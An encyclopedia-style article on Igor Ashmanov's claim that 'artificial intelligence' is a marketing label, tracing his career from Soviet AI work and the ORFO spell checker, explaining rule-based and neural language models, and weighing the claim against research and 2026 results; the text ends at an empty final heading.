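# Igor Ashmanov's view of "artificial intelligence" as a marketing label

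## Ashmanov's work in Soviet AI and language software, 1983 to 2005

Igor Ashmanov (born 1962) is a Russian software entrepreneur who began his career in an artificial intelligence department of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, then spent nearly two decades building and selling language software. Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to the field and the products meant to make computers do tasks that seem to need intelligence when people do them. Ashmanov is associated with the view that the term is a marketing label companies use to sell statistics and pattern-matching that involve no mind.

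Ashmanov's view carries weight partly because of his background. The Russian news site Накануне.RU introduced him as a specialist in artificial intelligence in *Ашманов*, the second part of an interview about AI, deepfakes and internet blocking. The description is fair, but most of his early experience was with a kind of language program quite unlike the chatbots of the 2020s.

### Mathematics and the Computing Centre

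Ashmanov comes from a Moscow family of mathematicians. His father, Stanislav Ashmanov, was a professor at Moscow State University who wrote on optimisation and linear programming. His mother and grandmother had graduated from the university's Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics, and he took his degree there in 1983, specialising in abstract algebra. His entry in Math-Net.Ru, an index of Russian mathematical publications, lists one paper, a 1985 article with A. Yu. Ol'shanskii on group theory, not language or computing.

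His first job was in the AI department of the Academy's Computing Centre in Moscow, as an intern researcher and from 1985 as a research associate. He worked there on economic computing and on a dialogue system, a program that exchanges messages with its user in ordinary language. By 1987 he had moved on to spelling software. This work therefore lasted at most four years, and for the last two he was also a postgraduate student in algebra.

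AI work at the Computing Centre in those years relied on symbols and stored knowledge. Germogen Pospelov (1914–1998), whom the Computer Museum's *Germogen Sergeevich Pospelov* calls the founder of the Soviet school of AI, led a team there that built programs around explicit models of a subject. One of them, MAVR, designed heating and refrigeration equipment. An engineer described the device in professional terms. The program turned the description into a semantic network (a graph of concepts linked by their relations), matched this to a second network of mathematical relations, and assembled a working program from ready-made modules. It finished the draft design for a 12-unit refrigeration plant in 8 hours of computer time, while a project team would have needed between 1,600 and 3,800 person-hours. That comparison leaves out the work of putting the knowledge into MAVR, which was the most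 labour-intensive part of this approach.

In a 1991 collection of essays, Pospelov called the name of his field, "artificial intelligence", a metaphor and wrote that "modelling or imitation of thinking is not yet real thinking". He thought the term had done the science more harm than good. He compared the computer to a piano or a violin, an instrument that one can play well or badly. In his judgement, even a very good program modelled only one fragment of intellectual activity, and a genuine artificial intelligence would have to act on its surroundings and be affected by their reactions.

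Pospelov, a leading figure of Soviet AI at the institution where Ashmanov began, denied in print that the term "artificial intelligence" should be taken literally. The Computer Museum biography does not mention Ashmanov, and the resemblance between the two men's views does not prove that Ashmanov got the idea from Pospelov. Pospelov also believed that AI in his pragmatic sense had revolutionized information technology, and he was not complaining about salesmen.

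### ORFO and the language business

In 1987 Ashmanov joined the developers of ORFO, a Russian-language spelling checker, at the company Informatic. He was responsible for its linguistic corpus, the body of language data the program used. He also directed work on an electronic dictionary, an interlinear translation program, a hyphenation system and a full-text search engine. Around the attempted coup of August 1991, most of the ORFO developers, including the team leader, left for the United States. Ashmanov stayed and took over the project. IBM licensed ORFO in 1992, and Microsoft chose it in 1994 for the Russian edition of Microsoft Office. Informatic's spelling modules remained in that edition until the 2010 version.

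Ashmanov shares the credit for ORFO. RAIRI's *Oleg Grigoriev*, a staff page at a Russian research institute, names Grigoriev as the developer of ORFO, "the first Russian spell checker". Grigoriev also worked at the Computing Centre, from 1980 to 1989, and the page lists him as founder and chief executive of Informatic from 1989 to 2010. The 1989 founding date is hard to reconcile with Ashmanov joining Informatic in 1987. Perhaps the project is older than the company, or one of the dates is wrong. Together, the two accounts support the view that ORFO was a team's work and that Ashmanov was one of its developers and later its manager.

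In 1995 he defended a thesis on the architecture and industrial implementation of applied linguistic systems, based on the structure and algorithms of ORFO. According to Math-Net.Ru, it earned him the degree of Candidate of technical sciences, which is roughly equivalent to a PhD. Some English biographies list his degree as Doctor of Science, which is a separate, higher degree in Russia.

Ashmanov left Informatic in the same year as the thesis, ending his ORFO period. He co-founded MediaLingua, which bought exclusive electronic rights to the dictionaries of the Russian Language publishing house and turned them into the MultiLex series of bilingual dictionaries. In 1999 he moved to Rambler, then a large Russian web portal with its own search engine, as director of software research and development, and in 2001 he became its chief operating officer. Rambler introduced a new search core while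 he was in management. Its ownership also changed three times in about a year and a half, and none of the new owners cared much about the search engine. He left in May 2001.

His next company, Ashmanov & Partners, helped create the Russian market for search engine optimisation, which means making clients' websites appear higher in search results. It also wrote a spam filter, which Kaspersky Lab bought in 2005 for an estimated $3 million. That same year Ashmanov and his wife, the software entrepreneur Natalya Kaspersky, founded Nanosemantics, a chatbot company.

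Most of this work was commercial, and it gave Ashmanov real expertise in making language software run on customers' machines and in selling it. That expertise differs from an AI researcher's and gives him no special authority on what a machine can understand. His experience running a marketing firm may, however, help him recognize a marketing label.

### Language by rules

A rule-based system is a program whose behaviour follows dictionaries and rules that people have written. Spelling shows how it works, and Russian spelling shows it especially well, because a Russian noun changes its ending according to its role in the sentence. The word for "table", стол (*stol*), has ten different forms. A checker could store all ten, and do the same for every other noun, but it is more economical to store the stem стол once, with a label that refers to a table of endings:

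| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | no ending | -ы |
| Genitive ("of") | -а | -ов |
| Dative ("to") | -у | -ам |
| Accusative (object) | no ending | -ы |
| Instrumental ("with") | -ом | -ами |
| Prepositional ("about") | -е | -ах |

If a user types столами ("with tables"), the program tries splitting the word at different points, looking for a known stem followed by an ending permitted for that stem. Splitting after three letters gives сто, the Russian word for "hundred", but -лами is not a valid ending for any stem. Splitting after four gives стол, which is in the dictionary, and -ами, which is in the table of endings for that stem, so the program accepts the word.

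If the user types столоми, the program again finds the stem стол, which leaves the ending -оми. The table contains -ом and -ами but not -оми. No other way of splitting the word works either, so the program marks it as an error. To suggest a correction, it can change or delete one letter at a time and keep whatever passes the same test. Changing the second о to а gives столами, and deleting the last letter gives столом, "with a table".

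Lebedev (2004) built a free Russian spelling package, separate from ORFO, from the same components. It has one file of affixes, the parts that attach to a stem, and a set of dictionaries, including separate ones for abbreviations, geography and science. ORFO, a commercial product, also checked grammar and style.

The method generalises to word forms that nobody typed into the dictionary. Once a linguist has entered the stem завод ("factory") and given it the same label, the program accepts заводами. If the checker rejects a good word, a programmer can trace the mistake to a missing stem or a wrong label, repair it, and be fairly sure of what the repair will change.

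The weakness is that someone has to write everything down. The program marks a new surname or slang word as an error until a person adds it. A checker that looks at words one by one also misses a wrong word that is spelled correctly. If someone types стол ("table") instead of стал ("became"), the sentence says that somebody "table a doctor", and the program finds no error. A comic English poem about the same problem begins "Eye have a spelling chequer"; it is a variant of one that Jerrold Zar wrote in 1992. Catching such errors takes rules about neighbouring words and a very long list of exceptions to those rules.

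### Language by counting

Machine learning sets a program's behaviour by fitting it to examples, so that nobody has to write the rules. For language the most important version is next-word prediction: giving each possible next word a probability based on the text so far. (Strictly, modern systems predict pieces of words.)

The simplest way to do this is to count. Take a small invented collection of text in which "the" occurs 200 times before one of four nouns, 80 of them in the phrase "on the":

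| Preceding words | table | floor | moon | book | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| the | 50 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 200 |
| on the | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80 |

The probability of a next word is its count divided by the total for the row. If the program uses only the last word, "the", the probability of "table" is $p = 50/200 = 0.25$. If it uses the last two words, "on the", the probability is $p = 40/80 = 0.5$. The longer context makes "table" more likely, even though the program contains no rule about furniture or prepositions.

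To compare predictors one needs a score, and the usual one is the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the program gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the text continues with "table". With $p = 0.25$ the loss is $-\ln 0.25 \approx 1.39$. With $p = 0.5$ it falls to $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$. The first figure corresponds to a blind choice among four equally likely words and the second to a choice between two. A certain and correct prediction, $p = 1$, has a loss of zero, while a word with a probability close to zero produces a very large loss when it turns up after all. Training means lowering the average of this number over a great deal of text.

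Counting quickly runs short of data. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million possible two-word contexts and $10^{16}$ possible four-word ones, far more than any library could fill, so most rows of the table stay empty. If "on the samovar" never occurs in the collection, the table gives "samovar" a probability of zero after "on the", and the loss becomes infinite the first time the phrase appears in new text. Engineers can fix this by reserving a little probability for unseen words or using shorter contexts. But the table still treats every word as an isolated label, so even ten thousand sentences about cups don't improve its predictions about mugs.

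### From the table to a neural network

A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many simple weighted sums, whose weights change during training. It replaces the table of counts with a calculation. Each word of the context enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear step (for example, replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results to the next layer of sums. At the end comes one score $s$ for every word in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

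$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If an untrained network gives each of the same four nouns a score of 0, each has a probability of 0.25. If the next word in the training text is "table", the loss is 1.39. Training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Here, that raises the score of "table" and lowers the other three. Once the score of "table" is 1.10 higher than the others, its probability is $3/(3+1+1+1) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. These are the same two values as before, but the program reached the second by adjusting weights instead of looking up a row of counts.

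The network improves on the table of counts when a sentence was not in its training data. Training also adjusts the lists of numbers that stand for words, and words that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar lists. Suppose training has given "cup" the numbers (0.9, 0.1), "mug" (0.8, 0.2) and "moon" (0.1, 0.9), and that the weights leading to the score for "table" are 2 and −1. Then "cup" contributes 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7 to that score, "mug" contributes 1.4, and "moon" contributes −0.7. Even if the training data included "the cup is on the table" many times and "the mug is on the table" never, the network will still give "table" a high score in the second sentence. A table of counts that used the whole phrase as context would have an empty row for "the mug is on the".

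The network also lacks the traceability of programs like ORFO. Whatever it has learned about mugs is spread over many weights that also serve other words, so a programmer cannot correct one mistake by adding a dictionary entry.

A large language model is a neural network of this kind trained on very large amounts of text, and usually trained further after that. It uses much longer contexts than two words and has vastly more weights, but the measure in the first stage of training is still $-\ln p$. The formula has no term for spelling, grammar or truth, but anything in the training text that helps to predict the next word can lower the loss. For a sentence that begins "The capital of Mongolia is", the name of the city helps.

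## What Ashmanov has said about AI, from the neural-network boom to 2026

Calling AI a marketing label can be a complaint about the name or a description of how the systems work. It can also be a denial that any machine understands, wants or experiences things, or a judgement that the products are of little use. A person can accept one of these views and reject another. Pospelov, for example, thought the name was misleading but the technology was revolutionary.

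Ashmanov's quoted remarks from 2020 to 2026 mostly concern who controls digital systems and what those systems do to their users. In press accounts of three public events and the headlines of a two-part interview from July 2026, he does not call AI a marketing label or appeal to his years at the Computing Centre or to ORFO. He may well have made the claim elsewhere, but these remarks are a poor basis for guessing how he would argue it.

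### Before ChatGPT

Neural networks spread quickly after 2012, when one of them won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In the following years, Ashmanov's public role had more to do with internet policy than with neural networks. He joined working groups on the digital economy at the Presidential Executive Office and the Ministry of Communications, and a similar council at the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. He also lectured at two military academies on big data, social networks and information warfare. These posts let him present his views to officials, but they don't show what he thought about neural networks.

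In September 2020, Ashmanov spoke at an online roundtable on human rights and digital technology organised by the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights, which advises the Russian president. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2020), he asked for a legal right to protect one's digital identity, which he described as "essentially the right to stop using digital technology as such". He argued that people without a smartphone are already losing rights.

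His example came from schools in the city of Perm, where commercial companies had installed cameras and tracking systems. The companies said they were trying to prevent school shootings, which Ashmanov called a pretext. He said that schoolchildren need personal space and that the measures "violate a whole list of human rights". This objection applies whether or not the tracking software deserves to be called intelligent, and if anything it gets stronger the better the software works.

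### One answer for a child

The clearest quotation from Ashmanov on AI products dates from May 2024. By then he was a member of the human rights council. Its head, Valery Fadeyev, complained at an event in St. Petersburg that two Russian voice assistants, Alisa and Marusya, refused to answer political questions. He had asked who the Donbas, a region of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims, belongs to and what happened in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022. He said ChatGPT at least gave both sides' opinions.

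Ashmanov disagreed with that model for children. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024), which cites the newspaper Kommersant, he stressed that companies were marketing the assistants as companions for children, and he saw no point in nuanced replies. "A child should have only one answer," he said, and he applied the same rule to teenagers learning history. Alexander Kraynov, director of AI development at Yandex, which makes Alisa, replied that avoiding such questions was the best option for now because a wrong answer could lead to a ban and, in some areas, criminal prosecution.

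Ashmanov objects here to marketing a program as a friend, which is different from marketing statistics as intelligence. He also assumes that the assistant influences children, who will listen to it and may believe it.

His demand is also hard to meet. The training text of a large language model contains conflicting accounts of any war, so its answers to the same question can vary. To make the answer consistent, a company has to train the model further towards it or add a filter that catches the question and returns a prepared reply. Such a filter can be a small rule-based system, which is much closer to Ashmanov's early work than the language model is. With either method, somebody has to choose the answer. In 2020 Ashmanov defended schoolchildren against the companies that were watching them. His 2024 position is also meant to protect children, but it gives whoever runs the assistant more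 power over them.

On 30 November 2026 the business newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported a proposal from within the council for a law to protect children by forbidding AI systems to imitate friendly conversation with users. Whoever drafted it, the proposal deals with artificial companions, the same kind of product that Ashmanov described in 2024, but it would restrict how a chatbot behaves, whereas he had spoken about the content of its answers.

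### The call for regulation

Ashmanov raised the subject with Vladimir Putin at the council's meeting in December 2025. TASS's *AI is double-edged sword* briefly reports his point that regulation of AI is still lacking. Putin called the issue important and very difficult, and said that something should be done but "no one knows exactly what to do". He said Russia would lose everything it values if it refused to use such tools or used them thoughtlessly.

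A call for regulation implies that AI systems have effects worth regulating, but not that they have minds, since governments also regulate cars and medicines. The setting also affects how much can be inferred from the exchange. The council has about 60 members, whose positions The Moscow Times (2025) described as increasingly pro-Kremlin, and Putin had replaced several members just before the meeting. Ashmanov raised a gap in the law, Putin agreed that it existed, and in TASS's account neither proposed a particular rule.

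### The interviews of July 2026

Накануне.RU published the first part of its interview with Ashmanov on 20 July 2026. In the headline, he criticises the authorities for trying to solve social problems by technical means. According to the line beneath it, personal data leaks on a massive scale and nobody is held responsible. The topics include social networks and fraud. These subjects can connect, because a fraudulent caller who has a victim's name and address from a leaked database is more convincing, and blocking one messaging service leaves the database in circulation.

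Throughout this period, the harms Ashmanov warns about come from people and institutions. Companies put cameras in schools and sell chatbots to children as friends, organisations lose personal data without consequences, and officials try to solve social problems with technology. These harms could occur whether or not AI has a mind, so his concerns are consistent with the belief that AI is only statistics but do not support it.

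The second part appeared on 22 July. Накануне.RU worded the headline as a statement by Ashmanov that Russia will not catch up with the United States in AI and needs "asymmetric actions". In Russian strategic language, an asymmetric response means countering a stronger rival with different and usually cheaper means instead of matching its strength.

Pessimism about Russia's position was not unusual that month. Kiselev (2026) gave his commentary for the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center an even blunter title, *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, and began by discussing the concentration of political power in a small circle of people. Ashmanov's headline is notable because he is associated with the view that AI is a marketing label. If AI were only an empty label, falling behind in it would not harm a country, and there would be no need to respond.

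The headline is, however, consistent with a narrower scepticism. Someone could believe that large language models understand nothing and also that a country without good ones will be weaker. The headline does not show how Ashmanov himself would reconcile these two ideas, but it is evidence against the reading that he thinks the technology is unimportant.

### His commercial interest

Ashmanov has business reasons to care about how people talk about AI. He has been involved with the chatbot company Nanosemantics, and in December 2025 TASS identified him as chief executive of Kribrum, which monitors and analyses social media. Running such firms teaches a person what the products can do and where they fail, which helps in judging a sales pitch.

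When Ashmanov, who sells chatbots, tells the public that AI is just pattern-matching, he plays down his own product, so his trade is no reason to distrust him on that point. His views on regulation deserve more caution, because new rules can hurt some companies and help others, and a businessman who sits on a presidential council has a better chance than most of influencing them. Nothing in his quoted remarks, however, shows that he wanted regulation to help his business.

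### Two blunter sceptics

Other Russians said outright in 2026 that there is no "artificial intelligence". The historian Vardan Bagdasaryan (2026) did so in *Опасная метафора* ("A dangerous metaphor"), an interview with the nationalist newspaper Zavtra published on 3 December, where he called the expression a metaphor. In his view, it attributes a human characteristic, intellect, to a technical system, which leads people to think of the machine as human. He considers this dangerous because humans should act and technology should only be their tool.

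Pospelov had also called the term a metaphor, in 1991, but he was worried about the damage to his science, whereas Bagdasaryan believes that people are declining morally, socially and intellectually. In his view, conversation with AI first replaces human company, and then people forget how to deal with each other. He cites falling results in PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, as evidence of intellectual decline. Falling scores alone are not enough to establish that AI is the cause, since much else in schools and homes has changed too. They also have no bearing on whether a machine can be intelligent. His social argument even depends on chatbots being fairly good at conversation, since otherwise few people would prefer them to human company.

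Anatoly Wasserman, a deputy in the State Duma, expressed a similar view in June. Vesti.ru (2026), in *"Его не существует"* ("It does not exist"), quoted him as saying that artificial intelligence does not yet exist and that there are only "imitators of intelligence". The word "yet" limits his claim to present systems and leaves open the possibility of a real artificial intelligence later. He also said that people who use these imitators seriously damage their own intellect, and that checking AI output often takes more work than doing the job oneself. Whether checking takes more work depends heavily on the task, because some results are much easier to check than to produce.

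Wasserman advised against using AI at all. If he is right, Russia loses little by trailing the United States, and Ashmanov's call for asymmetric measures would not make sense.

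## How the claim stands against the evidence up to December 2026

Whether a country would lose anything by ignoring AI depends on what the systems can do, which is only one part of the claim that AI is a marketing label for statistics. The claim also includes a complaint about the name, a description of the systems as statistics, and a denial that machines have minds, while the part about ability is a charge that sellers exaggerate what mere pattern-matchers can do. Each part needs its own evidence, because refuting one may not refute the others. This division is editorial, not Ashmanov's.

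### The name

John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" for a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the following decades mainly as a series of disappointments. By the 2000s, many researchers were avoiding the term. Haigh quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who thought machine-learning experts might be irritated to have their work called AI because they associated the name with failed ideas. Haigh believes this was already out of date when Wooldridge's book came out in 2021.

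Companies attached an old name to a new technology, whereas the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names to make them exciting. According to Haigh, they did so because "machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical, while everyone knows artificial intelligence from films. People warned that large language models will kill us all would ask how, but most can picture a murderous AI because they have seen *The Terminator*. The name also encourages misplaced trust. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the opposing side challenged it, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too.

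Haigh presents this as his conviction and cites no company's internal discussion of what to call its products. But his account doesn't depend on a deliberate plan, because a name that attracts customers and investors will spread even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

The Russian term, искусственный интеллект, suggests a human mind more strongly than the English one does, so a Russian speaker has better grounds than an English speaker for objecting to the name. In slides for an expert panel in October 2019, O. V. Tarasenko, then a deputy minister of economic development, pointed out that English "intelligence" is not the same as "intellect" and is closer to an ability to act reasonably. Tarasenko nevertheless claimed on the next slide that AI can produce results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity, and on a later one called it "the new electricity".

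Advertising gives more systematic evidence. In *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026) studied 53 promotional YouTube videos from August 2022 to July 2024 for AI products aimed at designers and other creative workers. They divided the videos into 248 segments, labelled the verbal and visual content of each, and grouped the labels into six patterns of hype, several of which could appear in the same video.

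| Pattern | What the advertiser does | Videos (of 53) |
|---|---|---:|
| Mystify | Hides how the product works, inflates its performance, omits risks or calls it magic | 50 |
| Democratise | Promises that anyone can now do skilled work | 23 |
| Prophesy | Announces a revolutionary future or sells unfinished features | 16 |
| Anthropomorphise | Gives the product human traits | 15 |
| AI washing | Overstates the role or the superiority of AI in the product | 11 |
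| Fearmongering | Warns that people without AI will fall behind | 8 |

One video showed the slogan "the best Windows ever" in bold, with a note in tiny, pale type that the screens were simulated. The category behind the figure of 50 out of 53 is broad. It includes leaving out information about risks and compliance, which most of the advertisers did, and Zhu and colleagues say this helps explain the high count. They also found honest elements in many of the same videos, such as an explanation of the mechanism or a realistic demonstration. Their sample covers mostly Western products. It has no advertisements for ordinary software, so it can't show whether AI companies exaggerate more than others do.

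Only 15 of the videos gave the product human traits, even counting names such as "assistant" and "copilot". The companies more often presented their products as magic than as minds. Still, the advertising and Haigh's history both support the complaint that the name is promotional, though a buyer can learn very little about a product, good or bad, from a promotional name.

### What "statistics" leaves out

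Describing the systems as statistics is largely correct, since a large language model gets its weights from data and produces probabilities. But next-word prediction is now only the first stage of training. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, also credits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer, instead of for imitating examples.

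To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose a model answers 17 × 24 in one of two ways. Nine times out of ten it gives a number at once, and 10% of those answers are right. Otherwise it first writes out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and 90% of those answers are right. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the people who wrote the training text also answered at once nine times out of ten, training on next-word prediction does not push the model to change, because copying their habits keeps the loss low.

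In reinforcement learning the model produces many attempts, and a checking program gives each a reward $r$, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then shifts the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$r\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y),$$

where $y$ is the whole attempt, $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gave it, and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change in the weights that raises this logarithm fastest. The logarithm is the same one as in next-word prediction, but the text now comes from the model itself, and only successful attempts become more likely. If $q$ is the probability of writing out the steps, the expected reward is $0.1(1-q) + 0.9q = 0.1 + 0.8q$, so training pushes $q$ upwards. At $q = 0.9$ the model is right 82% of the time, and it no longer writes like the people it learned from.

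Researchers disagree about how much this adds. In the example, the model already had the better method but used it too rarely. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions of the same models. On an older set of mathematics problems, the ordinary versions solved about as many when given the same amount of computation for repeated attempts. The reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and on puzzles of medium difficulty. The older mathematics problems may have leaked into the training data, which could explain why the reasoning models led on the competition problems but not on the older set.

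With either kind of training, knowing the method isn't enough to know what the finished model computes. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. If the training text contains the sums of 10,000 of them, a model that had only memorised those sums could answer about 1.2% of the questions. A model that also gets the rest right must have learned a procedure that works like addition, even though addition isn't part of the formula for the loss. To find out whether a model has learned such a procedure, researchers have to test it on new sums or look inside it.

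In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model developed by their employer, Anthropic. A network's activity consists of unlabelled numbers, so they trained a second network that was easier to interpret to reproduce the internal steps of the first. The second network's parts, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features fed into which, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

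One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active as an intermediate step between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with that for California, the model answered Sacramento, which should not have happened if it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both this step and a memorised association.

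In another test the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Haigh had argued that building sentences one word at a time makes new ideas unlikely. The couplet is a modest counterexample to the reasoning behind that claim, because it shows that a program that produces one word at a time can still choose a later word in advance.

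The method has serious limits. The second network copies the first imperfectly, and it does not show how the model selects which earlier words to use. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their examples prove that intermediate steps and planning occur, but not how often. The researchers also work for the company that sells the model. Even so, a few well-tested examples are enough to refute the statement that such a model only recalls which words go together.

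### Pattern-matching and the puzzle experiments

The evidence that language models merely match patterns used to be strong. In 2024, Haigh tested ChatGPT with the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3, and ChatGPT explained this well. Haigh then wrote six variations, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped, and ChatGPT recommended switching every time. In one variation the host opened a door and revealed the car, and ChatGPT still advised the contestant to switch to the other closed door.

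Shojaee and colleagues at Apple turned this kind of test into an experiment. They chose four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules, and wrote simulators that checked every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $N$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^N - 1$ moves, or 7 moves for three disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each size.

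Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

The comparison between puzzles bears most directly on pattern-matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. If a solver relied only on the rules, its performance should not depend on how often people have written about a puzzle.

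Alex Lawsen objected within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. He also argued that the models cut long lists of moves short on purpose. When he asked for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. His request was also much easier in one respect, since textbooks contain many such programs and a model could have reproduced one from memory.

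Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about River Crossing and restricted that analysis to fewer than six pairs. They rejected the point about length because, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before the models reached their length limit. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still failed at around eight disks. It reliably solved River Crossing, however, with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hard cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution.

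The collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was partly real. Models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures, and a buyer who needed such a procedure had reason to be careful. The River Crossing result, which had looked most like dependence on familiar examples, was much weaker evidence.

### The mathematics of 2026

Later results make it very hard to maintain that these systems can only repeat patterns from their training text. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its hardest level, Tier 4, each spending some weeks on a piece of research and condensing it into a question whose answer a computer can check. According to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best score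 was about 5% in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, although Epoch had suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades.

Epoch had meanwhile corrected 12 of the set's 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. These changes cannot account for the rise. The 2025 models had solved three problems between them, and even with credit for all 12 corrected ones, they would have reached 15 out of 43, or 35%.

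A right answer can still come from a shortcut. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had tried numerical shortcuts on it, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

The invariant subspace problem is a stronger case, because nobody had an answer to copy. A quarter turn of the plane leaves no line through the centre in place. If the coordinates may be complex numbers, however, some lines do stay in place, because the turn sends the vector $(1, -i)$ to $(i, 1)$, which is $i$ times the original. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions has such a line. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional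 space with lengths and angles) maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. An internal Claude model had constructed an operator with no such subspace, and Anthropic's researchers read the proof, confirmed it and improved its presentation. They also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof for *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) and ran it through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces and not the wider class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

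Another case came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge worked with Claude and published millions of lines of Lean code to verify the proof, which takes up more than 250,000 pages. One can still call all this pattern-matching if the phrase covers finding a new mathematical object and proving what it does, but then the phrase no longer implies that the abilities are small.

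Announced successes do give a flattering picture of AI. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies publish their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose the cost or the amount of human help. They therefore chose 68 open problems from the list associated with Paul Erdős and gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem, with no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. The success rate is low, but solving two open problems on a budget of $20,400 is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only repeats its training data.

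Overselling also continues alongside real progress. In its announcement, OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test built on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles and lets it keep notes. Both scores are genuine. The news site EconoTimes (2026) traces the higher one to a different setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter.

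Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning, which needs a reward, because a computer can check proofs and numerical answers quickly, millions of times. No program can reliably mark a business strategy or a novel. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. If they are right, results in mathematics are a poor guide to how well the same model will advise a manager, and buyers should be most suspicious of claims about work that nobody can easily check. The videos that Zhu and colleagues studied advertised tools for that kind of work.

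### Performance without a mind

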